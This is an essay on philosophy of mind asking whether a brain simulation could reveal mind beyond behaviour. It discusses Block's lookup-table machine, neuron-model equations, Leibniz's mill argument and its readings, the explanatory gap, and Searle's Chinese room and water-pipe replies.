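# Can simulating the structure of a brain reveal anything about mind beyond behaviour?

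## What a brain simulation is, and what is being asked of it

A brain simulation is a computer model whose variables represent the states of a nervous system, such as the voltage across each neuron's membrane or the strength of the synapses, the contacts through which one neuron affects another. Neuroscientists build these models to find out how circuits of cells produce behaviour, and the best ones so far cover small animals such as worms and flies. Philosophers have mostly argued about a working simulation of a human brain, which nobody can yet build, because it seems to bear on an old dispute over whether inspecting the workings of a mind could ever show us the mind. Leibniz thought it could not, because a visitor walking around inside a thinking machine the size of a mill would find parts pushing one another but never a perception. In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), John Searle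 argued that even a simulation of the neurons in a Chinese speaker's brain would not understand Chinese.

Suppose researchers scan the brain of a woman called Anna and run a simulation of it. When someone asks about her childhood, or tells a joke she has never heard, the simulation responds as she would. This is a behavioural match: the two systems give the same outputs to the same inputs, whatever goes on inside them. The researchers can also stop the simulation at any instant, read every variable in it, change one and let it run on. The question is what they can learn this way, beyond the fact that the simulation responds as Anna would.

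### Why good answers seemed too little

Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, argued against the view that intelligence, by which he meant the possession of thought or reason, is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. He described a machine that has this capacity but plainly does not think.

English has a finite number of words, so the number of strings of sentences that a person could type in an hour is also finite, though enormous. In the thought experiment, a large team of programmers goes through these strings and puts on a tape only those that read as conversations in which the machine's side always makes sense. To keep the personality consistent, they might use the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When the interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence,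 B. When the interrogator types C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. This continues until the hour is up.

Nobody could build this machine. If the interrogator had only a thousand sentences to choose from at each of twenty turns, the tape would need to hold $10^{60}$ conversations. But Block was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and a machine that is possible in principle is enough for that. He also thought the method would work beyond conversation. An intelligent being could have sense organs with limited resolution. It could then receive only finitely many sequences of stimuli in a given time, and a table could in principle control a robot's response to each one.

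The machine's replies are as good as Aunt Bertha's, but it has, in Block's phrase, "the intelligence of a toaster". Any pun it prints is one that a programmer thought of beforehand. Block argues that this verdict relies on the ordinary concept of intelligence, even though we ordinarily judge intelligence by what people say and do. His example is a chess player, Jones, who holds his own against two grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. Once we learn Jones's method, we stop admiring his chess, and we don't need a new definition of intelligence to do so.

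Block claimed only that at least one kind of inner process disqualifies a system from being intelligent. He did not think that an intelligent being must process information as humans do. He imagined Martians who are our equals in conversation and commerce but whose psychology works quite differently, and he called it chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. He acknowledged that he could not specify the "richness" of processing that the machine lacks. Because his argument is about intelligence, it does not show which inner processes, if any, are accompanied by experience.

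### How a simulation of neurons runs

A neural simulation starts from a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which and by how many synapses, and contains no stored replies. Researchers make the map by slicing a preserved brain very thinly, imaging the slices with an electron microscope and tracing each cell from slice to slice. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) describes how the map fits into a single matrix $A$, whose entry $A_{ij}$ is the number of synapses from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$. Most entries are zero. The others can have a sign, positive where neuron $j$ excites neuron $i$ and negative where it inhibits it.

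This is only the wiring. The matrix leaves out how much current each synapse passes, how long the signal takes to arrive and how each cell behaves electrically. Most modellers who work from a connectome cover the gap with a deliberately crude assumption, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which treats the cell as a single container that charges up and slowly leaks:

$$\tau \frac{dV}{dt} = -(V - V_{\text{rest}}) + R\,I(t)$$

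Here $V$ is the voltage across the membrane, $V_{\text{rest}}$ is the value it settles to if nothing disturbs it, $I(t)$ is the incoming current, $R$ is the membrane's resistance, and $\tau$ is a time constant that sets how fast the charge leaks away. When $V$ reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike and $V$ drops back to a reset value.

A computer advances this equation in small jumps. The examples in BindsNET's *Neural model specifications*, the documentation of a software package for spiking networks, use steps of one millisecond. If we treat each incoming spike as an instantaneous kick, one step for neuron $i$ is

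$$V_i(t+\Delta t) = V_{\text{rest}} + e^{-\Delta t/\tau}\bigl(V_i(t) - V_{\text{rest}}\bigr) + w\sum_j A_{ij}\,s_j(t)$$

where $s_j$ is 1 if neuron $j$ has just fired and 0 if it has not, and $w$ is the change in voltage that a single synapse causes.

For illustration, suppose the resting and reset voltages are both −60 millivolts, the threshold is −50, $w$ is 0.5, the time constant is 10 milliseconds and the step is 1 millisecond. At each step, the neuron's voltage then keeps about nine tenths of its distance from rest. Several excitatory neurons contact the neuron through eight synapses each, so a spike from any of them raises its voltage by 4 millivolts. One inhibitory neuron contacts it through four synapses, so a spike from that neuron lowers the voltage by 2 millivolts. One of the excitatory neurons fires at every step, and the inhibitory neuron also fires at step 3.

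| Step | Voltage after the leak (mV) | Change from incoming spikes (mV) | New voltage (mV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −60.0 | +4 | −56.0 |
| 2 | −56.4 | +4 | −52.4 |
| 3 | −53.2 | +4 − 2 | −51.2 |
| 4 | −52.0 | +4 | −48.0, so it fires and resets to −60 |

Without the inhibitory spike, the voltage would have reached −49.2 at step 3, and the neuron would have fired a millisecond earlier. The simulation now includes the neuron's own spike in the same sum for every neuron it contacts. The rest of the simulation repeats this update for every neuron at every step.

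Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, ran a model of this type with about 127,400 neurons of the adult fruit fly's brain. They based each neuron's sign on its predicted neurotransmitter and took the other electrical constants from earlier work, which left one free parameter, corresponding to $w$ above. They could still use this sparse model to identify many of the cells that drive feeding.

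Access to the variables does separate a system like this from Block's tape. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) gives a toy case. The paper argues for a form of functionalism, the view that having a mind consists in having the right causal organisation, in whatever material. Its toy system has two internal switches, $x$ and $y$, each 0 or 1, and an input $u$. At each tick, $x$ takes the old value of $y$, and $y$ becomes 1 if exactly one of the old $x$ and $u$ was 1. The output is $x$. If both switches start at 0 and the input is a 1 followed by 0s, the output runs 0, 0, 1, 0, 1. A lookup table can store that sequence, along with the right one for every other series of inputs, and nobody could tell the two apart from outside. But if we force $y$ to 0 after the first tick, the original system's output stays at 0 from then on. We can't make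 the same change to the table, because no part of it does the job of $y$.

The laboratory can test Anna's simulation in the same way, on a vastly larger scale. It can silence a group of simulated neurons and compare the effect with what happens when a drug or an injury silences the same group in a living brain. If the effects keep matching, the researchers know that the simulation's answers arise in much the way that Anna's do, which rules out the tape. The positions in this debate differ on what else, if anything, the researchers have learned.

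### Simulation, emulation and duplication

Neuroscience has a standard distinction between simulation and emulation. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adopts it from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for the field. A simulation matches a target system's outputs without necessarily reproducing the internal causal dynamics behind them. An emulation matches the outputs by implementing those dynamics, at a chosen level of biophysical detail.

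Their illustration is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may reproduce the diarist's style and opinions very well, but the diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it. If asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, the model will probably make something up. An emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

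Philosophers tend to use "simulation" more widely, for any computer model whose variables represent the states of a target system. In that sense, an emulation is an especially demanding kind of simulation. The wider sense is more useful here because Searle's argument is meant to hold however faithful the model becomes.

How demanding is an emulation? In the online edition of the survey, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, set a minimum. The model must

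- cover approximately all the neurons;
- respect an accurate connectome at the level of synapses;
- represent the diversity of cell types;
- use at least point neurons, meaning neurons without spatial shape, like the one in the table above;
- run at the timescale of spikes.

The two editions set slightly different thresholds for counting a brain as whole. The report requires 90 per cent of the neurons, while the online edition requires 95 per cent of the neurons across 95 per cent of the volume. The fly model probably falls short of the minimum, because it gives every neuron the same electrical constants and so captures little of the variety of cell types.

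A model that meets the minimum is only a candidate. Zanichelli and colleagues assess faithfulness separately, by how well the model's predictions match the living brain, and they leave consciousness out of the survey. The phrase "at a chosen level" also matters, because a model can reproduce the dynamics of spikes exactly and contain nothing that corresponds to ion channels, hormones or the glial cells that surround neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues treat the question of which details matter as an empirical one, to be answered by testing whether the predictions get worse when a detail is left out. This test finds the details that matter for activity and behaviour, but it would miss any feature of brains that mattered for experience and made no difference to either.

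Duplication is stronger still. Kanai and Ma say that one system duplicates another when it reproduces the other's physical constitution as well as its organisation, at the level of description in question. A second brain grown from the same kinds of cells and wired in the same way would be a duplicate of Anna's. A program running on silicon chips could not be a duplicate, however well it emulated her brain, because it would be made of different material. Nobody disputes this, but people disagree about whether a mind requires duplication, and Kanai and Ma hold that it does not.

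### What is being asked

People who argue about brain simulations are often asking different questions. Some want to know whether the simulation has a mind while it runs. In September 2026, after hobbyists connected a newly released fly connectome to video games, Mineault thought it necessary to write that nobody had uploaded a fly and that the virtual fly brains were not conscious.

Whether a simulation explains the mind it models is a separate question from whether it has a mind itself. Parents produce minds without explaining them, and a laboratory that copied a brain neuron by neuron from a scan might do the same. A simulation could also help to explain a mind without having one, just as a weather model can help to explain a storm without producing any wind.

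Another question is whether a simulation could be evidence about which theory of mind is right. An observation favours one theory over a rival only if it is more probable on the first than on the second. Suppose a simulation of Anna's brain complains of a headache. A functionalist expects the complaint because the causal organisation that leads Anna to complain is present in the machine. A biological naturalist, who holds that minds depend on specific biological powers of brains, expects it for the same reason but denies that the simulation feels pain. The complaint therefore doesn't favour either theory. Someone can be certain that the simulation has a mind and still accept that running it didn't test either theory.

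"Mind" also covers several things. Searle's example is about understanding, which means grasping what words mean rather than just handling them correctly by rule. Experience is what it is like for a subject to perceive or feel. A newborn baby in pain presumably has experience but understands no words, so an argument that a program lacks understanding does not by itself show that it feels nothing. Leibniz's "perception" is broader than either, since he allowed perceptions that the perceiver is unaware of.

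Philosophers are divided on these questions. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* reports the answers of 1,785 philosophers polled in 2020, of whom a little over a thousand answered each question discussed here. One question was about Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following rules for symbols he cannot read. Of those who answered, 67 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that the room does not understand, and 18 per cent towards the view that it does. Yet functionalism was the most popular theory of consciousness, with 33 per cent, followed by dualism with 22. These answers may be compatible, because the original room follows a rulebook and does not simulate a brain, so a functionalist can say that it has the wrong internal organisation.

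The survey also asked about mind uploading, in which a digital emulation replaces someone's brain. Fifty-four per cent called it death and 27 per cent survival. The question was whether the original person survives, not whether the emulation has a mind, so someone who called it death could well think that Anna's emulation has thoughts and feelings of its own.

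## Leibniz's argument that no inspection of the parts explains a perception

The visit to the thinking mill takes up one paragraph of the *Monadology*, the short summary of his philosophy that Leibniz wrote in 1714. Section 17 goes like this:

1. Perception, and whatever depends on it, is inexplicable in mechanical terms, by the shapes and motions of bodies.
2. Suppose there were a machine whose structure made it think, sense and perceive.
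3. We could imagine enlarging it, keeping all its proportions, until we could walk into it as we walk into a mill.
4. Inside, we would find only parts that push one another, and never anything to explain a perception.
5. So we should look for perception in a simple substance, and not in something composite such as a machine.

For Leibniz, a simple substance, or monad, is a thing with no parts, and a human soul is one. The tour of the machine is meant to persuade us of step 1. Enlarging the machine doesn't change how it works, because in the physics of his day small bodies pushed one another by the same rules as large ones. It only removes the objection that the parts are too small to see.

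Leibniz had used the mill before. In 1702 he wrote to Pierre Bayle, the French author of a celebrated philosophical dictionary, about a conversation with John Toland, who held that matter could become able to think much as it can become round. Leibniz had told Toland that even eyes "as penetrating as you like" would not help. We would no more find the origin of perception among the smallest parts of a body than in a watch with its works in full view, or in a mill. (The fullest version of this letter may be a draft that he never sent.)

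The mill appears again in the Preface to the *New Essays*, Leibniz's reply to John Locke. Locke had suggested that God might have given some systems of matter the power to think. Leibniz answered that we cannot conceive of sizes, shapes and motions combining to produce something that thinks. He concluded that thought could occur in matter only if God joined the matter to a substance that thinks by nature, or put thought into it by a miracle.

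Leibniz sets no limit in these passages on what the machine can do. He told Bayle that a machine could produce "the most wonderful things in the world" but could never perceive them. He could allow this because he held that minds and bodies never act on each other, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz’s Philosophy of Mind* explains. If a pin pricks Smith and he feels pain, the pain comes from an earlier state of his mind, and if he wants to raise his arm and does, the movement comes from an earlier state of his body. Leibniz thought God had arranged at the creation for the two series of states to match.

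On this view, a perfect simulation of Anna's brain and body should reproduce everything she says and does, because her mind never caused any of it. Leibniz could agree that the simulation talks about her childhood exactly as she would and still deny that it perceives anything.

### What Leibniz meant by perception

In section 14 of the *Monadology*, Leibniz uses "perception" to mean a passing state that represents many things in something simple. Tim Crane, in *Leibniz and the Problem of Consciousness*, compares this to what philosophers now call intentionality, the property of being about something. Perception in this sense need not be conscious, and Leibniz used a separate word, "apperception", for consciousness. He argued that when we wake from a stupor and become aware of our perceptions, they must have come from earlier perceptions, since only a perception can give rise to another. He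 concluded that we had perceptions while we were unconscious.

Crane concludes that the mill is not about consciousness. He also doubts that section 17 is aimed at materialism, a word that never occurs in the *Monadology*. On his reading, Leibniz wanted to show that nothing composite could perceive, and the trouble for materialism is a by-product. His doubt about materialism is harder to sustain for the letter to Bayle and the *New Essays*, where Leibniz is plainly answering people who thought that matter might think. But the point about consciousness holds for all three texts. Leibniz was asking something closer to whether Anna's simulation represents her kitchen than to whether it feels anything.

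### From "inexplicable" to "not a property of matter"

Even if inspecting the mill persuades us that nothing in it explains a perception, it doesn't follow that nothing in it perceives, since we might have missed the explanation, or there might not be one. Paul Lodge (2014), in *Leibniz's Mill Argument Against Mechanical Materialism Revisited*, identifies the missing premise as a principle that Leibniz held from early in his career. In a letter of 1669, Leibniz wrote that we must not credit bodies with any property whose cause we cannot derive from their essence, and he made a similar point in print in 1691.

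Leibniz's argument concerns mechanical bodies, which are extended and impenetrable and move only when something pushes them. He holds that the properties of such a body must follow from its nature. A ball's roundness meets this requirement, because being round is one way of being extended. If perception belonged to a body, it too would have to follow from size, shape and motion, and if it doesn't, it must belong to something else. Lodge thinks that most of Leibniz's opponents would have accepted this principle. Even Locke accepted it for the natural properties of bodies, and made an exception only for what God might add.

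Leibniz also had a theological reason for the principle. Stewart Duncan explains in *Leibniz's Mill Arguments Against Materialism* (2012) that Leibniz believed God would not create a world in which properties attach to things for no intelligible reason.

The same principle led Leibniz to a mistake about gravity, though. Shortly before the mill appears in the Preface, he argued against Newton that matter, miracles aside, has no power to attract other matter, because nobody could conceive a mechanical explanation of how it would do so. Duncan traces the mistake to the demand for a mechanical explanation, in which small bodies push and pull one another like the parts of a clock.

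The mill argument rests on the same demand, which makes it awkward to apply directly to a brain simulation. The variables in Anna's simulation represent voltages and currents, which depend on electrical forces that Leibniz would probably have disliked as much as gravity. A claim about parts that push one another doesn't cover those forces. Anyone using the argument today has to claim that no physical process can explain perception. Duncan is not sure that allowing other kinds of physical process makes perception any easier to explain, but he takes the failure over gravity to show how hard it is to judge reliably what is inexplicable.

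### Why a machine might be unable to explain a perception

Leibniz's commentators disagree about why he thought perception could not be explained in mechanical terms. What a perfect simulation could reveal about mind beyond behaviour depends on which of them is right.

It may simply follow from his definition of perception. Lodge and Marc Bobro read section 17 in this way, and Duncan finds the argument in the letter to Bayle:

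1. Perception is the expression of many things in something simple.
2. A mill, a mirror or a brain can express many things, but it is not simple.
3. So no mill, mirror or brain perceives.

Expression is a regular correspondence between two things, such as a map and a city. Leibniz told Bayle that nothing visible comes closer to thought than the image in a mirror, and that traces in the brain could be no more accurate than that image. But a mirror doesn't perceive what it reflects, and a more accurate image wouldn't make it perceive, just as repeatedly folding a surface never makes it a solid body.

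If this is the argument, a perfect simulation adds nothing. Anna's simulation may correspond to her brain variable by variable, but that only means it represents her brain accurately, and the machine that runs it still has parts. The argument also applies to Anna's living brain, which has parts too, so on Leibniz's view only her soul perceives. If God can join a thinking substance to a human body, he can presumably join one to a computer, and reading out the variables would not tell us whether he had.

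Nobody who thinks that matter can perceive will grant the first premise. Duncan doubts that Leibniz ever hoped to convert Toland with the argument. He takes it as meant to explain where Toland went wrong to people who already share Leibniz's philosophy. He also denies that it is the argument of section 17. He reads sections 16 and 17 together as arguing for the definition, so they can't assume it. In section 16 Leibniz points out that even our slightest thought has variety in its object, and in section 17 he rules out a machine as the thing that has the thought. Lodge replies that Leibniz already has the definition by section 14, where he merely gives the name "perception" to something he has shown that every simple substance has.

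Margaret Wilson, whose reading both Duncan and Lodge discuss, thought that Leibniz was concerned with the unity of consciousness:

1. When someone sees green and smells cabbage at the same time, both sensations belong to one experience of one subject.
2. A material machine always divides into parts.
3. No description of the parts accounts for the single subject.
4. So no mechanical description explains conscious perception.

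Wilson connected this with the argument, which Kant later discussed, that representations divided among different beings never add up to a whole thought. If each of six people thinks of one word of a sentence, nobody has thought the whole sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads Leibniz in a similar way, and quotes a 1695 passage where he says the soul gives us a "true unity", the "I", which no artificial machine could have. Lodge objects that Leibniz allowed perceptions without consciousness, so the unity of consciousness can't be what makes perception in general inexplicable.

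Researchers could find where the signals for green and for cabbage come together in Anna's simulation, then cut the connection and see whether the simulation still describes a single scene. That would explain why Anna talks as one subject. Someone persuaded by Wilson's argument would answer that many cooperating parts can produce a unified description, and that the researchers still haven't found the one subject who has the experience. It is hard to think of a further measurement that would help.

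Marleen Rozemond (2019), in *Leibniz on Internal Action and Why Mills Can't Think*, rejects the appeal to unity altogether. She thinks that the argument relies on the activity of perception and the passivity of matter. With the steps that Lodge supplies for a similar reading, it runs:

1. Perceiving is active. It is something that a thing does.
2. Any natural property of a thing is a modification of its nature, which means a limited way of having that nature.
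3. Matter is by nature passive. It moves only when something else moves it.
4. Limiting a passive nature cannot produce anything active.
5. So perception is not a natural property of matter.

There is good textual evidence that Leibniz's mill argument rests on the passivity of matter. In "On the Souls of Men and Beasts", he writes that matter is merely passive and that perception consists in some action, and then introduces the example of the mill. Rozemond also sees traces of a separate argument, in which perception is an action of a thing on itself, whereas the parts of a machine act only on one another.

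No simulation could test the passivity of matter, because modellers have to assume some physics before they can write the program. But physics itself counts against the idea that matter is passive, since electrons repel one another without being pushed. Leibniz himself held that matter is naturally active, and he used the passive conception against opponents who accepted it.

Duncan's own reading of the *New Essays* and the *Monadology* gives the tour of the mill more to do:

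1. However closely we look at the machine, we cannot conceive how shapes and motions could produce a perception.
2. Whatever is natural to a thing is explicable from its nature.
3. So perception is not natural to a machine.
4. We should not explain minds by miracles.
5. So we should reject the view that a mind is a machine.

Leibniz believed the first premise because of his definition of perception. But he hoped that a materialist who rejected the definition would still accept the premise after imagining a look around the mill.

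On this reading, a simulation could matter a good deal, because the first premise is false if anyone can supply the explanation. The researchers are better placed to do so than Leibniz's visitor, who can only look. Suppose they find a group of simulated cells whose activity corresponds to the layout of Anna's kitchen. They work out how the connections between these cells update that activity as she moves, and how other cells use it to guide her hand to a cup behind her. They would then have begun to explain how a machine can represent a kitchen, and representing things is a large part of what Leibniz meant by perception.

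The explanation, rather than the fact that the simulation runs, would count against Leibniz. If the researchers copied every cell from a scan without knowing how any of it worked, they would be in the same position as the visitor to the mill.

### Leibniz's own warning

Leibniz knew that it is risky to argue from what we can't conceive. In his *Reply to Bayle*, also written in 1702, he said that our inability to conceive something does not prove it impossible, since the difficulty may lie only in our imagination. To prove it impossible, he said, we must show where it conflicts with reason. Ten years earlier he had dismissed one of Descartes's arguments for separating mind from body as a flimsy sophism. Descartes had argued that he was not a body because he could doubt whether he was one.

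To reconcile the mill argument with this warning, Duncan points to the Preface, where Leibniz says that we must not deny what we merely fail to understand, but may deny, within the order of nature, what is "absolutely unintelligible". Leibniz was consistent about this when he discussed an argument he attributed to Hobbes, that there are no immaterial minds because we cannot conceive of one. He disputed the claim that we can't conceive of one, but did not object to the inference. Still, as Duncan admits, Leibniz never gave a way to tell what is absolutely unintelligible from what nobody has understood yet. A visitor who finds nothing in the mill to explain a perception therefore can't know whether the explanation is impossible or just not yet understood.

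Lodge defends Leibniz by arguing that he could point to a conflict with reason, because perception requires a unity that no composite thing has, or an activity that no passive thing has. This satisfies Leibniz's own standard, but it makes the argument depend on doctrines about simple substances and passive matter that few people now hold. Without them, it depends on the visitor's bafflement, which Leibniz himself said is not enough.

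### The gap without the monads

Philosophers who don't believe in monads have still thought the visitor's difficulty is real. In *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"*, Robert Cummins describes it as a gap between two vocabularies, which he calls "Leibniz' Gap". We explain what people do by their beliefs, desires and intentions, but we describe brains in terms of cells and synapses. So even someone who is sure that the mind is the brain will get data "in the wrong vocabulary" by looking at a brain. Cummins imagines a psychology camera that would take a snapshot of a living brain and show the beliefs and desires in it. To build one, we would have to know which brain states are which beliefs, and at present we don't.

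*Introduction: The mind as computer* discusses the same gap and gives a functionalist answer. If we walked through an enlarged engine, we would not realise just by looking that the camshaft lifts the valves. A part is a valve lifter because of what it does, and we can't in general tell what a thing does from its shape. The chip in a calculator would baffle most of us even more, and neuroscientists have since tried their methods on a real microprocessor. On this view, the visitor to the mill lacks a functional analysis, which is an account of the job each part does and of how those jobs together give the whole machine its abilities.

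A simulation is well suited to such an analysis. Suppose the researchers suspect that a certain pattern of activity in Anna's simulation is her belief that it is raining. They can delete the pattern on a rainy day and see whether the simulated Anna goes out without an umbrella even though she still wants to stay dry, or insert it on a sunny day and see whether she takes one.

Cummins thinks computer models have already narrowed the gap. They show that a physical device can carry out the processes the models describe, although they leave open whether the brain does it in the same way. He also notes that this approach treats consciousness as inessential to understanding thought.

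Joseph Levine focused the problem on consciousness in *Materialism and Qualia* (1983), which introduced the term "explanatory gap". He compared the statement that heat is the motion of molecules with the statement that pain is the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre that carries pain signals. Once we know how moving molecules melt ice and make gases expand, we understand why heat does what it does. The firing of C-fibres might similarly explain why people in pain wince and pull away, but it would not explain why pain feels the way it does. In a passage that Polger and Sufka quote, Levine says that nothing about C-fibre firing seems to make it naturally "fit" the feel of pain any more than some other feel. He presented this as an argument about what we can explain, and it leaves open that pain is nothing but brain activity.

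If Crane is right, Levine's gap differs from the one Leibniz described, because Leibniz's perceptions need not feel like anything. Levine's gap also looks harder to close. A functional analysis might fully explain how a state of Anna's brain represents her kitchen, but it is much less clear that one could explain why her toothache hurts.

David Chalmers, in *Consciousness and Its Place in Nature* (2003), gave a general reason to expect that no physical account would close it:

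1. A physical description specifies only structure and dynamics, that is, how things are arranged and how they change.
2. From truths about structure and dynamics, we can deduce only further truths about structure and dynamics.
3. Truths about experience are not simply truths about structure and dynamics.
4. So we cannot deduce truths about experience from a physical description.

Anna's simulation consists of a matrix of connections, a list of voltages and a rule for updating them. The matrix is structure and the rule gives the dynamics. From these we could deduce that the simulation will say "ouch", which is also dynamics. If Chalmers is right, we know before anyone switches the machine on that no readout will let us deduce that it is in pain.

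The same goes for a complete readout of Anna's own brain, and Anna is sometimes in pain. So the argument can't show that the simulation feels nothing. Chalmers himself thinks that a simulation with the right organisation would be conscious.

The third premise is the most open to dispute. A functionalist can say that to be in pain is to have a certain causal organisation. The truth about Anna's pain would then be a truth about structure and dynamics, even if it doesn't seem like one to us. Much of the support for the premise comes from our apparent ability to imagine all of the structure and dynamics without any experience. This is close to what Leibniz's visitor reports, and his warning about imagination applies to it too.

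### Would the visitor recognise a perception?

A common complaint about the mill argument is that it begs the question. Crane points out that Leibniz is attacking the view that perception *is* a mechanical process. If that view is right, a visitor who sees the mill's parts pushing one another is seeing what explains perception. Crane repeats a comparison from Searle, who also discusses the mill. Someone small enough to walk around inside a molecule of H₂O would find nothing wet there, but the molecular structure of water may still explain why it is wet.

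Paul Churchland made a related reply in *The Engine of Reason, the Seat of the Soul* (1995). The visitor may look straight at a perception and fail to recognise it. His failure to find one is evidence that the mill contains none only if he would probably have recognised one. A visitor who knows about cogs and levers but has no theory of how perception works would report finding no perceptions whether or not the mill contained any.

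Lodge complains that this reply answers an argument Leibniz never gave. Churchland takes Leibniz to mean that we don't *observe* mental states in the mill, but Lodge finds no basis for that in the text. On Lodge's reading, Leibniz claims that the visitor finds nothing to *explain* a perception. That reading is fair, but Leibniz's argument still fails, because we need the right concepts to find an explanation too. A visitor who knew nothing about the forces between molecules could not explain wetness, however long he spent among them. Similarly, people once thought that no mechanism could explain life.

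Churchland's reply is less effective against Levine. The attraction between molecules explains how water clings to a surface and spreads over it, and once we understand this, wetness no longer seems mysterious. Nobody has given a comparable account of why the firing of C-fibres hurts. Churchland's reply gives us a reason not to assume that we will always lack such an account, but it doesn't provide one.

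In *What Exactly is the Explanatory Gap?*, David Papineau (2010) argues that there is no account to give of how brain activity produces experience. He observes that once we have learned that water is H₂O, nobody asks why water is found wherever H₂O is. They are the same thing, so there is no connection between them to explain. Someone who learns that George Orwell was Eric Blair can ask why Blair used a pen name, but it makes no sense to ask how Blair gives rise to Orwell. If pain is the firing of certain cells, asking why the firing produces pain is the same kind of mistake.

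Papineau accepts that the question keeps bothering us about pain but not about water. He thinks this is because we can't help thinking of mind and brain as two things, so we keep looking for a link between them. If he is right, even a perfect simulation of Anna's brain would leave us feeling that something was missing, but that feeling would not be evidence against the identity of mind and brain.

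One answer draws on the point in Levine's *On Leaving Out What It's Like* that we can distinguish how external objects appear from how they really are, but can't do this for conscious states. Water looks clear and continuous, and we can explain that appearance separately, as an effect of H₂O on our eyes. We can't set aside how a pain appears, because how it appears is how it feels, which is what we wanted to explain. Papineau could still be right that pain and the firing are identical, but his account of why we find this hard to believe is not itself a reason to believe it. We would need other evidence for the identity.

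The obvious evidence for identifying a pain with a brain state is that the two always occur together, but this evidence fits more than one identity. Suppose that whenever Anna reports a pain, a certain group of her cells fires, and that the firing has characteristic causes and effects. Pain might be the firing of those living cells, or it might be having a state that plays the same causal role, whatever that state is made of. *On Leaving Out What It's Like* recalls that materialists adopted the second option early on because it allows a creature with no C-fibres to be in pain. On the first option, a simulation of Anna's brain feels no pain, and on the second it may well. The firing and the causal role always occur together in Anna's own brain, and the simulation would complain of a headache whichever option is true.

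## Searle's argument that simulated neurons do not understand

Searle thought that minds depend on what brain cells can physically do, and that a program which copied only the pattern of their activity would leave this out. He first argued against a much simpler kind of program. In the 1970s, Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one of Searle's examples, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. If asked whether the man ate the hamburger, a program of this kind can answer that he didn't, even though the story doesn't say so, because the program has general information about restaurants.

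Searle used the name "strong AI" for the view that such a program literally understands the story and also explains how people understand stories. To test this view, he imagined doing the computer's job himself. He sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a book of rules in English. The rules tell him which shapes to send out in response to which other shapes. He doesn't know that the people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions, and the shapes he sends out answers. His answers become as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions in English about English stories, which he understands. He understands none of the Chinese, even though he has everything the program could give him.

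Searle later put the argument into numbered premises, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* lists as his "Derivation from Axioms". In outline:

1. Programs are formal. They specify what to do with symbols by the symbols' shapes alone.
2. Minds have contents. A belief about hamburgers is about hamburgers.
3. Form by itself is neither the same thing as content nor enough to produce it.
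4. So running a program is not enough, by itself, for having a mind.

Searle uses the room to support premise 3. The words "by itself" matter because a program only ever runs on some physical machine, and the argument leaves open that a machine could think because of its physical properties. Searle said that our brains are machines and that they think. He expected an artificial machine to think too if it had a nervous system sufficiently like ours. He accepted that a brain runs any number of programs, in the sense that we can describe it as running them, but he denied that this is why it thinks.

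### The brain simulator and the water pipes

Schank's program contained facts about restaurants but none about brains. Researchers at Berkeley and MIT therefore suggested to Searle a program that simulates the actual sequence of neuron firings at the synapses of a native Chinese speaker as she reads stories and answers questions about them. They asked whether we could deny that this machine understands without also denying that the speaker does.

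Searle thought it odd for a believer in strong AI to propose copying every synapse. Strong AI was attractive because it held that the mind is related to the brain as a program is to a computer's hardware. If so, we could find out how the mind works without studying the brain, much as we can learn how a chess program works without studying transistors. Someone who proposes to copy the synapses is no longer trying to say which program the mind is.

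That is a fair complaint about a research programme, but it doesn't bear on whether the copy understands. A functionalist can say that the organisation that matters is at the level of neurons, or that it may be at a higher level nobody has identified, in which case copying the neurons is a safe way to include it.

Searle's main answer is a second thought experiment. The man now operates an elaborate set of water pipes instead of sorting symbols. Each connection in the plumbing corresponds to a synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. When a question arrives, he looks up in his English instructions which valves to turn on and off. After he has turned the right ones, the answer comes out at the far end. Neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, and Searle calls it absurd to say that the two together do. For anyone still tempted by that view, he adds that the man could memorize the whole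 layout and do all the "neuron firings" in his imagination.

Searle concludes that the brain simulator is "simulating the wrong things about the brain". It reproduces the formal structure of the neuron firings, meaning the order in which synapses pass signals, but leaves out the brain's causal powers, above all its power to produce states that are about something.

When a real neuron fires, it releases chemicals that open channels in the next cell's membrane, whereas a computer simulating this adds one number to another. According to Searle, the only causal power a program has as a program is to produce its own next step when the machine is running. Any other powers belong to the hardware, and they can't be what makes the program a mind, since the same program could run on hardware without them. Searle takes one example of such hardware from the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who showed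 how to build a computer out of a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones.

Searle does not identify which of the brain's causal powers produce intentionality. He says that anything able to produce it must have powers equal to the brain's, and he calls this a trivial consequence of the fact that brains produce it. A modeller therefore cannot tell from the phrase "causal powers" what to add to a simulation.

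### Could the man and the pipes understand together?

According to the systems reply, which Searle heard at Berkeley, the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system does. That system includes the man, the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stored symbols. Searle answers by having the man memorise everything and work outdoors. The system is now entirely inside him, and he still doesn't understand Chinese. Searle concludes that the system can't understand it either, "because the system is just a part of him".

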